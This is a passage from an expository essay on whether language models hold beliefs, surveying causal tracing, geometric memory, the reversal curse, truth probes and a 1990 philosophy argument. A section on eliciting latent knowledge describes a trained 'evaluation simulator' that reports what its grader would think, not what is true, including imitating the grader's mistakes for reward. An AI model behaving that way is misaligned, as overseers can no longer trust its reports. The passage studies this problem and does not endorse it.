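2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the word vectors of the subject, so that the model usually gets the answer wrong.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the researcher puts one activation vector back to its clean value at a chosen token and layer, and lets the model compute the rest.

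If the probability of "hot" were 0.60 in the clean run, 0.10 in the corrupted run and 0.35 in the restored run, the noise would have lowered the probability by 0.50 and the restored vector would have raised it by 0.25. That increase is called the indirect effect. Repeating the restored run for every token and layer shows where a clean vector raises the probability most. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) describes the same procedure for prompts made of a subject and a verb, which are more like "Fire is" than a question about a landmark is.

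The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. Restoring a single vector at layer 15 of 48, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

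Meng and colleagues then restored early vectors while holding the feed-forward outputs at their corrupted values. Restoring a vector in the lowest layers now had little effect, so the answer must depend on the feed-forward layers above. The researchers concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network recall facts when the model processes the subject's last token, then tested this by rewriting facts there. Geva and colleagues gave a larger role to the lower feed-forward layers and to attention.

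Causal tracing is good evidence that information passes through a place in the model, but weaker evidence that the weights there store it. The vector at layer 15 contains everything that the word vectors and the earlier layers have added, so restoring it restores all of those additions. And because the noise damages only the subject and leaves the relation words intact, the method mainly detects where the model processes the subject.

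Peter Hase and colleagues reported in 2023 that the strength of the tracing effect at a layer is a poor predictor of how well an edit at that layer will work.

### Storage in other models

Nearly all of this early evidence came from GPT-style models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, testing each on 100 facts it had right. Causal tracing again pointed to early feed-forward layers in most GPT and Llama models. But in the Qwen models, restoring early attention outputs at the subject's last token had a large effect. DeepSeek models built on Qwen resembled Qwen, while the one built on Llama resembled Llama.

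Another test gave a different result. The researchers restored a clean vector but kept one kind of layer in its corrupted state, choosing the layers where the tracing effects were most concentrated. The table shows how much of the restoration's benefit this removed.

| Model | Attention kept corrupted | Feed-forward kept corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11% | 89% |
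| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 1.5B | 0% | 84% |

By this measure, feed-forward layers matter most in all four models, and attention matters least in the two Qwen-based ones. Choe and colleagues explain the conflict by noting that information can take another route when one attention layer fails. So they switched off five consecutive layers at a time and checked how many words related to the subject the model still produced. Switching off early attention layers this way greatly reduced that number in the Qwen-based models.

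The researchers conclude that these models rely more on attention than on feed-forward layers. A more cautious reading fits all three tests better, namely that early attention plays a larger part in Qwen than in GPT-2 and that feed-forward layers remain important in both. The pattern across families has exceptions, since early attention also mattered in GPT-2 Large and, in the switching-off test, in Llama 3.2 3B, and one DeepSeek model gave inconsistent results. Nobody has established what causes the differences. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights.

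Researchers would need to check each model before claiming that it stores "fire is hot" in its middle feed-forward layers. Jia and colleagues still list storage in feed-forward layers and storage in attention as competing hypotheses. They also describe a third approach, in which researchers cut connections between components to find the "knowledge circuit" that produces an answer. On this view, a fact is stored along a path through the network rather than in a single layer.

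### Lookup and geometric memory

A further dispute concerns the form in which weights hold facts. On the older view, they work as an associative memory, which is a lookup table of separate pairs. Each item $u$ has an arbitrary vector $\Phi(u)$, nearly at right angles to all the others, and a table of weights $W$ contains one term for each pair that occurred in training. The score for going from $u$ to $v$ is

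$$f(u, v) = \Phi(u)^{\top} W\, \Phi(v)$$

which is high for pairs in the table and close to zero for all others. The vectors themselves carry no information about which items belong together.

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) describe an alternative called geometric memory in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*. In its simplest form, there is no table and the score is $\Phi(u) \cdot \Phi(v)$, so the model learns the pairs by moving the vectors. Suppose a model learns that fire heats a kettle and that a kettle heats water. A lookup table would contain those two links and none between fire and water. A geometric memory might use unit vectors, with kettle midway between fire and water and 30 degrees from each. Kettle would then have a dot product of 0.87 with both fire and water, and fire and water would have one of 0.5 with each other, although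 no training example mentioned both.

#### The path-star experiment

The researchers used a path-star graph to see which kind of memory models form. In this graph, many separate paths of equal length lead outwards from a central node. The nodes have arbitrary names, so no pattern in the names could help. The model learned every link between neighbouring nodes, in both directions, until the whole graph was in its weights. For three quarters of the paths, it also learned to name the first node after the centre when given the node at the far end.

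This should be very hard with a lookup table. Before producing any output, the model would have to trace the path back from its far end one link at a time, through as many as ten links, without having been trained on the intermediate steps. Training did fail when the embeddings, the vectors for the nodes, were fixed at random values so that only a lookup table could form. With trainable embeddings, transformers reached up to 100% accuracy on paths that never appeared whole in training, in graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. Mamba, a type of network without attention, also succeeded.

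The vectors for nodes at the two ends of the same path lay closer together than those for nodes from different paths, so the model could find the answer in one step by choosing the neighbour of the centre that best matched the far end. This arrangement also appeared when the model trained only on single links and never had to find a path.

It is less clear why training produces the geometric arrangement. The networks had room for a lookup table, so a shortage of space doesn't explain it. Ease of learning doesn't either, since on a tiny graph a lookup formed within two training steps, while the geometric arrangement took about a hundred. In a simplified two-layer network, the vectors settled along the strongest modes of the table of links, much as word vectors do with co-occurrence counts, even though they were long enough to keep every mode. Noroozizadeh and colleagues leave the cause as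 an open problem and suspect that transformers mix both kinds of memory.

Geometric memory could let a model draw conclusions that no text states, which is one function of beliefs. But closeness can mislead, and the researchers note that such a memory may also produce false associations. Their evidence for this kind of reasoning comes only from artificial graphs.

#### Facts in the vectors or in the layer

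In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 invented subjects, each with up to 16 randomly assigned relations. The models learned a vector for each subject that was roughly the sum of vectors for its attributes. If "fire" worked this way, its vector would be a sum of parts for its temperature, colour and fuel. The feed-forward layer would then select the part relevant to the question, without containing any facts about fire.

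They tested this by freezing a trained model and writing a new set of random facts into the subjects' vectors. The unchanged feed-forward layer gave many correct answers about the new facts, which a layer that stored answers could not have done.

The models' mistakes are also consistent with this account. When the vectors had too few dimensions to store all the facts, about 80% of the errors gave another attribute of the right subject, as if a question about fire's temperature were answered with its colour. Random guessing would do this less than 1% of the time.

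But a feed-forward layer can also store the facts themselves. In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) calculated the weights of such a layer to store a chosen set of facts. When they replaced this layer with one that stored different facts, a one-layer transformer gave the new answers without further training, and its error on other text rose by only about 3%. Neither experiment can settle where a large language model stores its facts, because both used small networks built for the purpose.

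Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for their pattern in five ordinary language models with up to 14 billion weights. They trained linear maps to predict the answer's output vector from the model's activations at the subject's last token. They tested the maps on facts from Wikipedia that the models already got right. At the best layer, about three quarters of the way through the model, the maps ranked the correct answer first in 53% to 55% of cases, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. As with any probe, this doesn't show whether the model uses what the maps found, since the researchers altered activations only in their small networks.

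The two accounts may therefore describe different stages in the same large model. Early feed-forward layers could look up the attributes of "fire" and add them to its vector, and later layers could select among them. This would agree with the enrichment that Geva and colleagues found and explain why the original word vectors contain so much less information than the vectors in the middle layers.

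Some questions chain facts together, such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a transformer needs either a great many weights or very long vectors to answer such questions in one go. In their construction with long vectors, each subject's vector contains the answer to every possible chain. With eight relations and three steps, that is 512 answers. If the model can write down the intermediate answer first, a single layer with much shorter vectors is enough. So a model may have two facts in its weights but fail to combine them until it writes one out.

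### What the training text has to contain

A language model can store a text without storing its facts in a usable form. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li showed this in 2023 with biographies of 100,000 invented people that gave details such as birthplace, university and employer. They trained a model on the biographies and on questions about half of the people, then tested whether it could answer the same questions about the other half.

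When each person had a single biography, the model could reproduce the texts almost perfectly but answered only about 10% of the test questions. It answered about 97% when each person had five biographies that gave the same facts in different wording and sentence order.

Linear probes suggested an explanation. After varied training, a probe could read a person's employer from the activations at the person's name. After training on one fixed text, it could do so only after the model had processed the sentences that came before the employer in the biography. The model had tied the fact to a passage, so a question that began with the name did not retrieve it. In terms of the three steps above, varied wording makes enrichment of the subject work.

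A model can learn to recall some facts without seeing each one reworded. When some of the invented people had many biographies and others had one, the model also became much better at answering questions about the people with only one. It seems to have learned from the people with many biographies to attach facts to names in general.

#### From "A is B" to "B is A"

A model trained on varied wordings of a fact can still fail to recall the subject from its description if every wording names the subject first. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained models on invented statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". The models could then complete the statement, but when asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, they gave the right name no higher probability than a random name. The researchers called this the reversal curse.

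In tests, GPT-4 showed a similar gap for real people. It could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, 79% of the time, but given the parent's name, it could name the celebrity child only 33% of the time. Models can usually work out that B is A if "A is B" appears in the prompt, but they have trouble when they must retrieve the statement from their weights.

Key-value memory makes this unsurprising. In the tiny layer above, "fire" matches a key whose value raises "hot", but no key matches "hot". *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory that can recover any one of subject, relation and answer from the other two. It needs three cells for each pair of subject and answer, including one that leads from the answer back to the subject. This design is theoretical, and a trained model might work differently,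 but it shows that a feed-forward memory that recalls the answer from the subject does not automatically recall the subject from the answer.

The simplest geometric memory would let a model recall a fact in both directions, because the dot product of "fire" with "hot" equals that of "hot" with "fire". The failure of large models to reverse facts is therefore some evidence that they do not store such facts purely in this way. Even in the path-star experiment, Noroozizadeh and colleagues had to include both directions of each link to get it to work on large graphs, though small graphs may not need this.

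Later studies suggest that the failure comes mainly from how models are trained. In 2024 Olga Golovneva and colleagues trained models on ordinary text and on text with its word order reversed but names kept intact, which largely removed the failure on such tests. LLaDA, a 2025 model, is trained to fill in missing words anywhere in a text instead of predicting the next one. It was nearly as good at supplying the previous line of a Chinese poem as the following line, whereas GPT-4o was much worse at the previous line. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found in 2025 that ordinary models also handle reversals better if developers first have a model write out conclusions that follow from the training documents and add them to the training text.

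A newer chatbot may answer the question about Tom Cruise's mother in both directions without having overcome the problem. Its training text may state the fact in both orders, or it may search the web. If it reasons in writing, it could also list likely celebrities and check who each one's mother is, which only requires recall in the easy direction.

A language model should have little trouble saying what fire feels like or naming something hot, because people have written that fire is hot in many ways and with either word first, as in "fire is hot" and "as hot as fire". But the model may answer the two questions from links that it learned separately, while a person would normally answer both from one belief.

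## How activations separate true statements from false ones

A language model can store a link between "fire" and "hot" and still write that fire is cold, as it does in the witch's story. Someone who believes that fire is hot takes "fire is hot" to be true and "fire is cold" to be false. If a model does something similar, its activations should differ consistently between true and false statements. Researchers have built several kinds of probe to look for this difference.

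### Two ways to build a truth probe

The direct method is to train a linear probe, $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, on true and false statements, in the same way as the probe for grammar. Here $p$ is the probability that a statement is true. Researchers call $w$ a truth direction because $p$ rises as the activations $h$ move along it.

The usual score for such a probe, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher $p$ than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that ranks every false statement above every true one scores 0.

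A probe trained on activations from the last word of "Fire is hot" and "Fire is cold" could learn only to tell "hot" from "cold". Researchers therefore often end every statement with a full stop and read the activations there. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) tested six small models without the full stop and got an average score of 0.534 from the input vectors alone, before the models had computed anything.

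Collin Burns and colleagues introduced a method in 2022 that needs no labels. It relies on the fact that a statement $s$ and its negation cannot both be true or both be false. Training looks for a direction that makes the following quantity small across many such pairs:

$$\big(p(s) - (1 - p(\text{not } s))\big)^2 + \min\big(p(s),\ p(\text{not } s)\big)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term penalises a probe that gives every statement 0.5. If "Fire is hot" gets 0.9 and "Fire is not hot" gets 0.2, the total is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Giving both 0.5 would make the total 0.25. A probe that only detected the word "not" would also be perfectly consistent, so the method first removes that difference by subtracting the average activation of the sentences with "not" from each of those sentences, and doing the same for the sentences without it.

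The subtraction does not remove other wrong properties. For example, the property "true in the witch's story" assigns 1 to "Fire is cold" and 0 to "Fire is not cold", and these values are as consistent with each other as the correct ones.

### The trouble with "not"

A supervised probe can go wrong in a different way. Suppose a model's activations consist of two numbers. The first is positive for true statements and negative for false ones. The second is positive if the statement pairs "fire" with "hot" and negative if it pairs "fire" with "cold", whether or not it contains "not". A researcher trains a probe only on "Fire is hot" and "Fire is cold", and it learns $w = (1, 2)$ and $b = 0$.

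| Statement | True? | Activations | Score $w \cdot h$ | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire is hot | yes | (1, 2) | 5 | 0.99 |
| Fire is cold | no | (−1, −2) | −5 | 0.01 |
| Fire is not hot | no | (−1, 2) | 3 | 0.95 |
| Fire is not cold | yes | (1, −2) | −3 | 0.05 |

The probe classifies both training sentences correctly and both negated sentences incorrectly. In the training sentences, the number for truth always agrees with the number for the association between "fire" and "hot", so the probe could use either one to classify them. It gives more weight to the second number, which varies more, so it learns something close to the association.

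In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found this kind of failure in LLaMA 30B. They rebuilt a method by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, which used small neural networks as probes instead of linear classifiers, and applied it to three late layers of the model. After training on statements about other subjects, the probes classified 81% to 83% of statements about scientific facts correctly. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", their accuracy was only 37% to 41%, which is worse than guessing.

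The researchers then added the original scientific facts to the training data, along with 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated facts rose to only 53–60%. They also found that Burns and colleagues' method generalised poorly, and concluded that both methods probably detect something that merely coincides with truth in their training data.

Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler offered a more hopeful explanation in 2024. They proposed that models represent truth along two directions that span a plane in activation space. A general truth direction separates true statements from false ones, whether or not they contain "not". A polarity-dependent direction also separates them, but true and false switch sides when the statements are negated. These directions correspond to the two numbers in the table.

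To find them, a researcher computes the difference between the average activations of true and false statements, separately for affirmative sentences ($t_A$) and negated ones ($t_N$). In the table, $t_A$ is (2, 4) and $t_N$ is (2, −4). Their sum, (4, 0), points along the general direction, and their difference, (0, 8), along the polarity-dependent one.

Vicidomini measured these directions in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. The affirmative direction $t_A$ scored 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, where it nearly always ranked false statements above true ones. The general direction scored 0.954 on the negated statements. A probe's failure on negated statements therefore does not show that the model lacks an internal signal of truth that covers negation.

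*Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) also provides some causal evidence about how models handle "not". It studied two models as they judged whether one sentence follows from another. It identified one part of the activations corresponding to whether the sentences describe the same event, and another corresponding to whether they have the same polarity (both affirmative or both negative). Changing both parts together produced the predicted answer more reliably than changing either alone.

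### When one direction is enough

Whether a single direction can separate true statements from false ones depends partly on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a separate probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France". The probes from layer 4 onwards were nearly perfect on such sentences, but those from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0 on negated ones. Probes trained the same way in the middle layers handled both.

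The two directions that Bürger and colleagues described explain the change. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, which they had analysed, each accounted for about 33%. After that, the general direction accounted for the larger share. The two-direction plane seems to be a stage in the computation, during which the model is still combining "not" with the rest of the sentence.

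Truth directions also depend on the type of statement. Those for simple facts appeared in early to middle layers, while those for sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" appeared much later, presumably because the model has to work out the answer before comparing it with the one given. Probes also transferred less well as the number of steps increased. Asking the model to judge whether the statement was correct also changed the directions, and could help probes transfer between factual tasks.

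Vicidomini compared a single direction with a full linear probe on three sets of affirmative statements. The direction came from the differences between paired sentences such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet".

| Statements | Single direction | Full probe |
|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of common facts the model knew | 0.938 | 0.989 |
| 250 pairs from a set with many obscure facts | 0.792 | 0.854 |
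| 250 pairs from two different sets | 0.638 | 0.841 |

Vicidomini concludes that truth takes up more dimensions when the model knows less. The evidence for this is weak, because the gap between the two methods grows only from 0.051 in the first row to 0.062 in the second. The much larger gap for the mixed set is better evidence that the best direction varies with the kind of statement.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes for any one kind worked well on the others. After removing the directions that all kinds shared, the researchers still found directions that worked for one kind but hardly at all for the rest. They explain this by proposing that general and specialised truth directions coexist, and that an ordinary probe picks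 up a mixture.

A claim that a model has "a truth direction" can be tested only if it specifies the model, the layer, the definition of truth and the data, as Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*.

### Why training would produce a truth direction

Next-token training doesn't label sentences as true or false, so it isn't obvious why a model would learn to distinguish them. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that models learn to do this because true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to go on to claim that the earth is flat. A model that recognises the first claim as false can therefore better predict the next one.

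The evidence comes from news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event happened. In about 2% of their confident judgements, they marked an event as not having happened, and two such events appeared in the same article about twice as often as chance predicts. This supports the proposal only indirectly, because a true sentence like "the talks did not take place" also mentions an event that didn't happen.

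The researchers then built an artificial language in which truth clusters by design. Every text consists of a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute, such as "fire hot ice cold". With probability $\rho$ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. When there are very many attributes, recognising whether the first pair is true reduces the error on the last word by

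$$H(\rho) = -\rho \log_2 \rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

This is a full bit when half the texts are correct, 0.72 bits when 80% are, and 0.08 bits when 99% are.

#### How one layer can detect a false pair

The researchers analysed a transformer with a single attention layer that gives equal weight to every word so far. After training on this language, its weights had a regular structure. Suppose that fire goes with hot, water with wet and ice with cold:

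- A subject raises the score of its own attribute and subtracts its own vector. "Fire" adds one unit of "hot" and removes one unit of "fire".
- An attribute does the reverse. "Hot" removes one unit of "hot" and adds one unit of "fire", the subject it belongs to.

These contributions cancel completely for "fire hot" but not at all for "fire wet", because "wet" removes "wet" and adds "water". The summed vector is therefore longer for a false pair than for a true one.

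Layer normalisation, a standard step in transformers that rescales each vector, turns this difference in length into a difference in confidence. In this model, it divides the vector by its length. The next table shows the contributions at "ice", where the model predicts the last word, but leaves out the original vector for "ice" and the terms for position.

| Text so far | hot | wet | cold | Length | "cold" after normalisation |
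|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fire hot ice | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| fire wet ice | 1 | −1 | 1 | 2.45 | 0.41 |

At a temperature of 0.1 and with only these three attributes to choose from, the model gives "cold" a probability of 99.8% for ice after the true pair about fire. After the false pair, "cold" and "hot" each get 50%, so the error about fire makes the model less likely to give the correct answer about ice.

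Normalisation also lets a linear probe separate true statements from false ones. Without it, the probe's score at the first attribute would be the sum of one number for the subject and one for the attribute. The scores for "fire hot" and "ice cold" would then add up to the same total as those for "fire cold" and "ice hot", so no threshold could have both true pairs above it and both false pairs below it. Dividing by the vector's length breaks this equality. It makes any component that all the texts share, such as the one for position, larger after a true pair than after a false one, and a linear probe can detect that difference.

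In the experiments, models learned the individual facts within a few steps and took much longer to develop a truth direction. This order makes sense because a model cannot detect a mismatch with a fact it has not learned. The theory also predicts that false statements in a prompt will affect the text a model generates next, and ordinary pretrained models show this effect.

The artificial language is far simpler than real text, and a large model may detect truth in other ways. The theory also defines the "true" attribute as whichever one usually follows a subject in the training data. If most of the texts paired fire with cold, the same mechanism would classify "fire cold" as true.

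### Four requirements for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) set out four requirements that a direction separating true from false statements should meet to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree. In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (ACL 2026) tested language models against all four, training linear probes on the running total of activations at a position and on the outputs of single attention heads.

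**Accuracy** requires the probe's readings to be mostly correct where the model should know the answer. This matters because there is little point in attributing beliefs to a model if true beliefs do not help explain why it performs well. Mendozza and Søgaard found that large models separate true from false statements well. Probes also seem to generalise better in larger models. A comment on the post *how well do truth probes generalise* reports this for versions of LLaMA-2 ranging from 7 to 70 billion weights.

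**Coherence** requires the readings to fit together. A high value for "Fire is hot" should come with a low value for "Fire is not hot", and the method should also work for combinations such as "Fire is hot and ice is cold". Rewording a statement without changing its meaning should not change its value. Mendozza and Søgaard used calibrated probes, whose probabilities match how often they are right, and tested probes across datasets. They found only moderate coherence, the weakest of their four results. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found little exact coherence when it compared models' internal representations with a formal theory of probability. Imperfect coherence does not rule out belief, since people are not perfectly coherent either, but it makes any single reading less reliable.

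**Uniformity** requires that the same way of reading truth work for every subject. If a direction marked true statements about fire but false statements about cities, a researcher would need to know the subject before interpreting the reading. Mendozza and Søgaard found consistent directions across subjects when they trained the probes on diverse data, and Ying and colleagues found the same when they trained on all their kinds of data together. These results show that a common direction exists, but a probe trained on one subject may not find it.

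**Use** requires the model to rely on the representation to produce its output. Researchers test this by steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs. Mendozza and Søgaard found that steering along their probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour.

The paper reports particularly encouraging results for single attention heads. It concludes that its findings support the view that, on some standard philosophical accounts, language models can have attitudes like belief.

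#### Reading a direction and using it

A model may carry information about truth that it uses for only some purposes or not at all. When Ying and colleagues steered along directions specific to one kind of truth, the model became more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones. Steering along the general direction slightly reduced this relative confidence, so the direction that best met the uniformity requirement did poorly on use. This may be compatible with Mendozza and Søgaard's result, since an ordinary probe can contain both general and specific parts, and the specific parts could be responsible for that result.

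*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also reports that detecting deception in a model's activations and controlling it did not always go together.

Stronger evidence that models use these activations comes from cases where they retract their own answers. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) found that models tend to retract an answer when their activations mark it as incorrect, even if the answer is right. Steering the activations towards "correct" suppressed retractions, and steering them towards "incorrect" made retractions much more common. Models steered towards "incorrect" also tended to continue past the answer before retracting it, writing out information that could serve as a check, such as a person's birthplace. This is closer to how a belief works than a change in the probability of one word would be, because the same internal state affects both whether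 the model checks its answer and whether it withdraws it.

### Truth and what people would say

A direction could meet all four requirements and still track something other than truth. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that researchers can train and test probes only on well-settled claims, where truth coincides with many other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being accepted by scientists. For example, "fire is hot" is both true and what nearly everyone would say.

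A probe that gives coherent answers to a statement and its negation may detect popular opinion rather than truth. If most people would agree that fire is hot, most would reject the claim that it is not, so a probe for popular opinion also gives nearly consistent answers. Steering leaves the same ambiguity, because a model that writes what people would say will change its output if a researcher changes its estimate of what they would say.

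Popular errors can help show whether a probe tracks truth or popular opinion. Many people say that lightning never strikes the same place twice, so a probe for popular opinion should rate this as true. But the test can't distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for expert opinion, because both would rate the statement as false, and experts supply the labels that researchers use. To tell these two apart, a researcher would need questions on which the experts are wrong and the researcher knows better.

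Models can represent the facts separately from what someone believes. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) trained probes on single attention heads while models read stories in which a character's beliefs could differ from the facts. Probes on many heads could predict the facts, and probes on a smaller group in the middle layers could also predict the character's belief with over 80% accuracy. However, the stories themselves supply the facts, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model's general representation of truth reflects more than what people have written.

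Ying and colleagues tested whether truth probes track truth or the user's expectations. They instructed a model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that the user expected false statements, and they labeled true statements as lies. With these reversed labels, a probe that tracked truth should score near 0, and one that tracked the user's expectations should score near 1. The probes scored about 0.55, which fits neither account. The instruction seems to have disrupted whatever the probes were detecting.

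### Whether training can guarantee honest answers

Developers could try to train a model to report what it believes instead of reading truth from its activations. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge. "Latent" facts are those that the people asking cannot observe. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the problem mathematically and proves that a broad class of training methods cannot guarantee a solution.

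An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it gives the value that the system considers most probable. If the system is capable enough and has enough information, the honest answer is also the truthful one. Rewarding correct answers might therefore seem enough to make it honest.

Suppose developers train a system to report whether something is burning in a workshop. The system has a camera and a thermometer, but the person grading its answers sees only the camera picture. All the fires in training have visible flames, so the grader is always right. The system could learn to report whether there is a fire, or whether the grader would think there is one. Both policies get full marks in training. They give different answers only when something burns with a flame the camera can't detect, as hydrogen can in daylight. The honest system then reports a fire, while the other, which Friedl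 and colleagues call an evaluation simulator, reports none.

The paper's main theorem covers training that does not favor any one system over another if both perform optimally in training. If the grader makes no mistakes in training but would make some outside it, such training may produce the evaluation simulator. Another theorem covers graders who make mistakes in training. If a system can learn to predict these mistakes, it earns more reward by imitating them than by being honest, so every system that performs optimally will be an evaluation simulator.

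The main theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It rules out a guarantee of honesty, but doesn't establish how likely training is to go wrong. It also assumes that training is indifferent between the two policies, whereas real training may favour one, for example because it is simpler to learn. The proofs assume that the developers and the system divide the world into the same variables, and they cover only questions about the values of those variables. Without shared variables, the problem would probably be harder, since the system might have no concept that corresponds to the question.

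Most importantly for probes, the theorem applies to training that depends only on what the system does. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability to provide feedback. Reading the activations could in principle distinguish the two policies, because a system that knows about the hydrogen flame but reports no fire must represent the flame somewhere.

A supervised probe has a similar ambiguity, though. If the same grader supplies its labels, a direction for "there is a fire" and a direction for "the grader would think there is a fire" fit the training data equally well. To test which one the probe has found, researchers could train it only on the grader's labels, then try it on hydrogen flames and compare its readings with the thermometer's.

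## Whether shared weights contain separate beliefs

A truth direction separates "fire is hot" from "fire is cold" and true claims about cities from false ones, but that doesn't show that the model has separate beliefs about fire and Paris. A person can use or lose one of these beliefs without using or losing the other. A language model stores what it learned in training in one shared set of weights, so it is hard to say what would count as a single belief.

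Ramsey, Stich and Garon raised this problem in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990), long before large language models existed. They argued that if human memory works like a certain kind of neural network, people have no beliefs.

### The 1990 argument

The argument starts from three assumptions that common sense makes about beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues call them propositional modularity:

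- Beliefs are functionally discrete, so a person can gain or lose one at a time. Henry may wake from a nap and have forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, but nothing else.
- Beliefs have meanings, and these meanings support predictions. People who believe that a train will be late if it snows, and then learn that it is snowing, will usually expect the train to be late.
- Particular beliefs cause other beliefs and actions. Suppose Inspector Clouseau knows that the butler claims to have stayed at the village hotel and come back on the morning train. He also knows that the hotel is closed and that the train no longer runs. If he concludes that the butler is lying, common sense assumes that he relied on the fact about the hotel, the fact about the train, or both.

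Many older computer models of memory fit these assumptions. A semantic network, for example, has a separate node for each proposition, linked to the concepts in that proposition. A programmer can delete one node without changing the others, or check which nodes were active during a search.

Ramsey and colleagues then built a neural network, Network A, that stores propositions differently. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Eight inputs coded the subject of a sentence and the other eight coded its predicate, so "Dogs have fur" became 11000011 00001111. The network learned to give an output above 0.9 for ten true sentences and below 0.1 for six false ones.

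| Subject | True: they have | False: they have |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | fur, paws, fleas, legs | scales, fins |
| Cats | fur, paws, fleas | gills, fins |
| Fish | scales, fins, gills | legs, fleas |

If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the network has only 68 connection weights, plus five constants called biases. Each of these numbers contributes to many answers, always in combination with many of the others. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored proposition that dogs have fur played a part in a particular answer.

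They also trained Network B the same way, on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from Network A's in many places, and no identifiable part of it held the new proposition. Both networks store the information that dogs have fur, but the researchers found nothing in their weights that all networks storing that information would share.

They concluded that if the best theory of human memory turns out to be a network like this, then beliefs do not exist, just as caloric, the fluid once thought to explain heat, does not exist. They did not claim that human memory works this way. Their conclusion also requires the network to be a theory of thinking itself. If it described only the hardware on which a more orderly mind runs, beliefs could still exist in that mind.

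The argument can apply to language models even if they are not a correct theory of human memory. If propositional modularity is part of what "belief" means, and a model's weights contain no states that are separate in this way, then the model has no beliefs, whether or not people do.

The comparison of the two networks is weaker evidence than it seems, because training usually starts from random weights, and two networks trained on the same sixteen sentences could also end up with different weights throughout. To find out whether one belief can change alone, a researcher would have to alter a single trained network.

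### Activations, genes and six-year-olds

One reply is that the separate beliefs are in the activations. Each sentence, such as "Dogs have fur", produces its own pattern in the four hidden units of Network A. Ramsey and colleagues answer that a pattern lasts only while the network processes the sentence, whereas someone can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials and hardly ever think about it.

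Their critics then suggested that a lasting belief might be the network's disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues objected that all these dispositions depend on the same weights, so there would be no fact about which belief Clouseau used, the one about the hotel or the one about the train.

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, finds a gap in the argument. Even if no separate part of the network represents a proposition, it doesn't follow that the representation causes nothing, because a representation spread over many units could still have effects.

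A belief spread across a network's weights could be real at a higher level of description even if network theory did not refer to it. Egan compares it to the gene for sickle-cell anaemia. Geneticists can say that the gene causes the disease even if no general law of biochemistry mentions it. This also weakens the objection that networks with the same belief have nothing in common, since what they share might be found only at the higher level.

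Egan also replies that common sense includes no claim about how the brain or any other machine holds beliefs. By the age of six, children are good at explaining people's actions by their beliefs and desires, but there is no evidence that children have opinions about how the mind is built. On this view, which Egan calls minimalism, a belief is an internal state with a meaning and the right causes and effects, whether it occupies one place or many.

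Minimalism still denies beliefs to some things that behave as if they had them. Egan imagines a robot that behaves exactly like a person because Martian scientists move its limbs and speech organs by remote control. The robot has no beliefs of its own, because the causes of its behaviour lie outside it.

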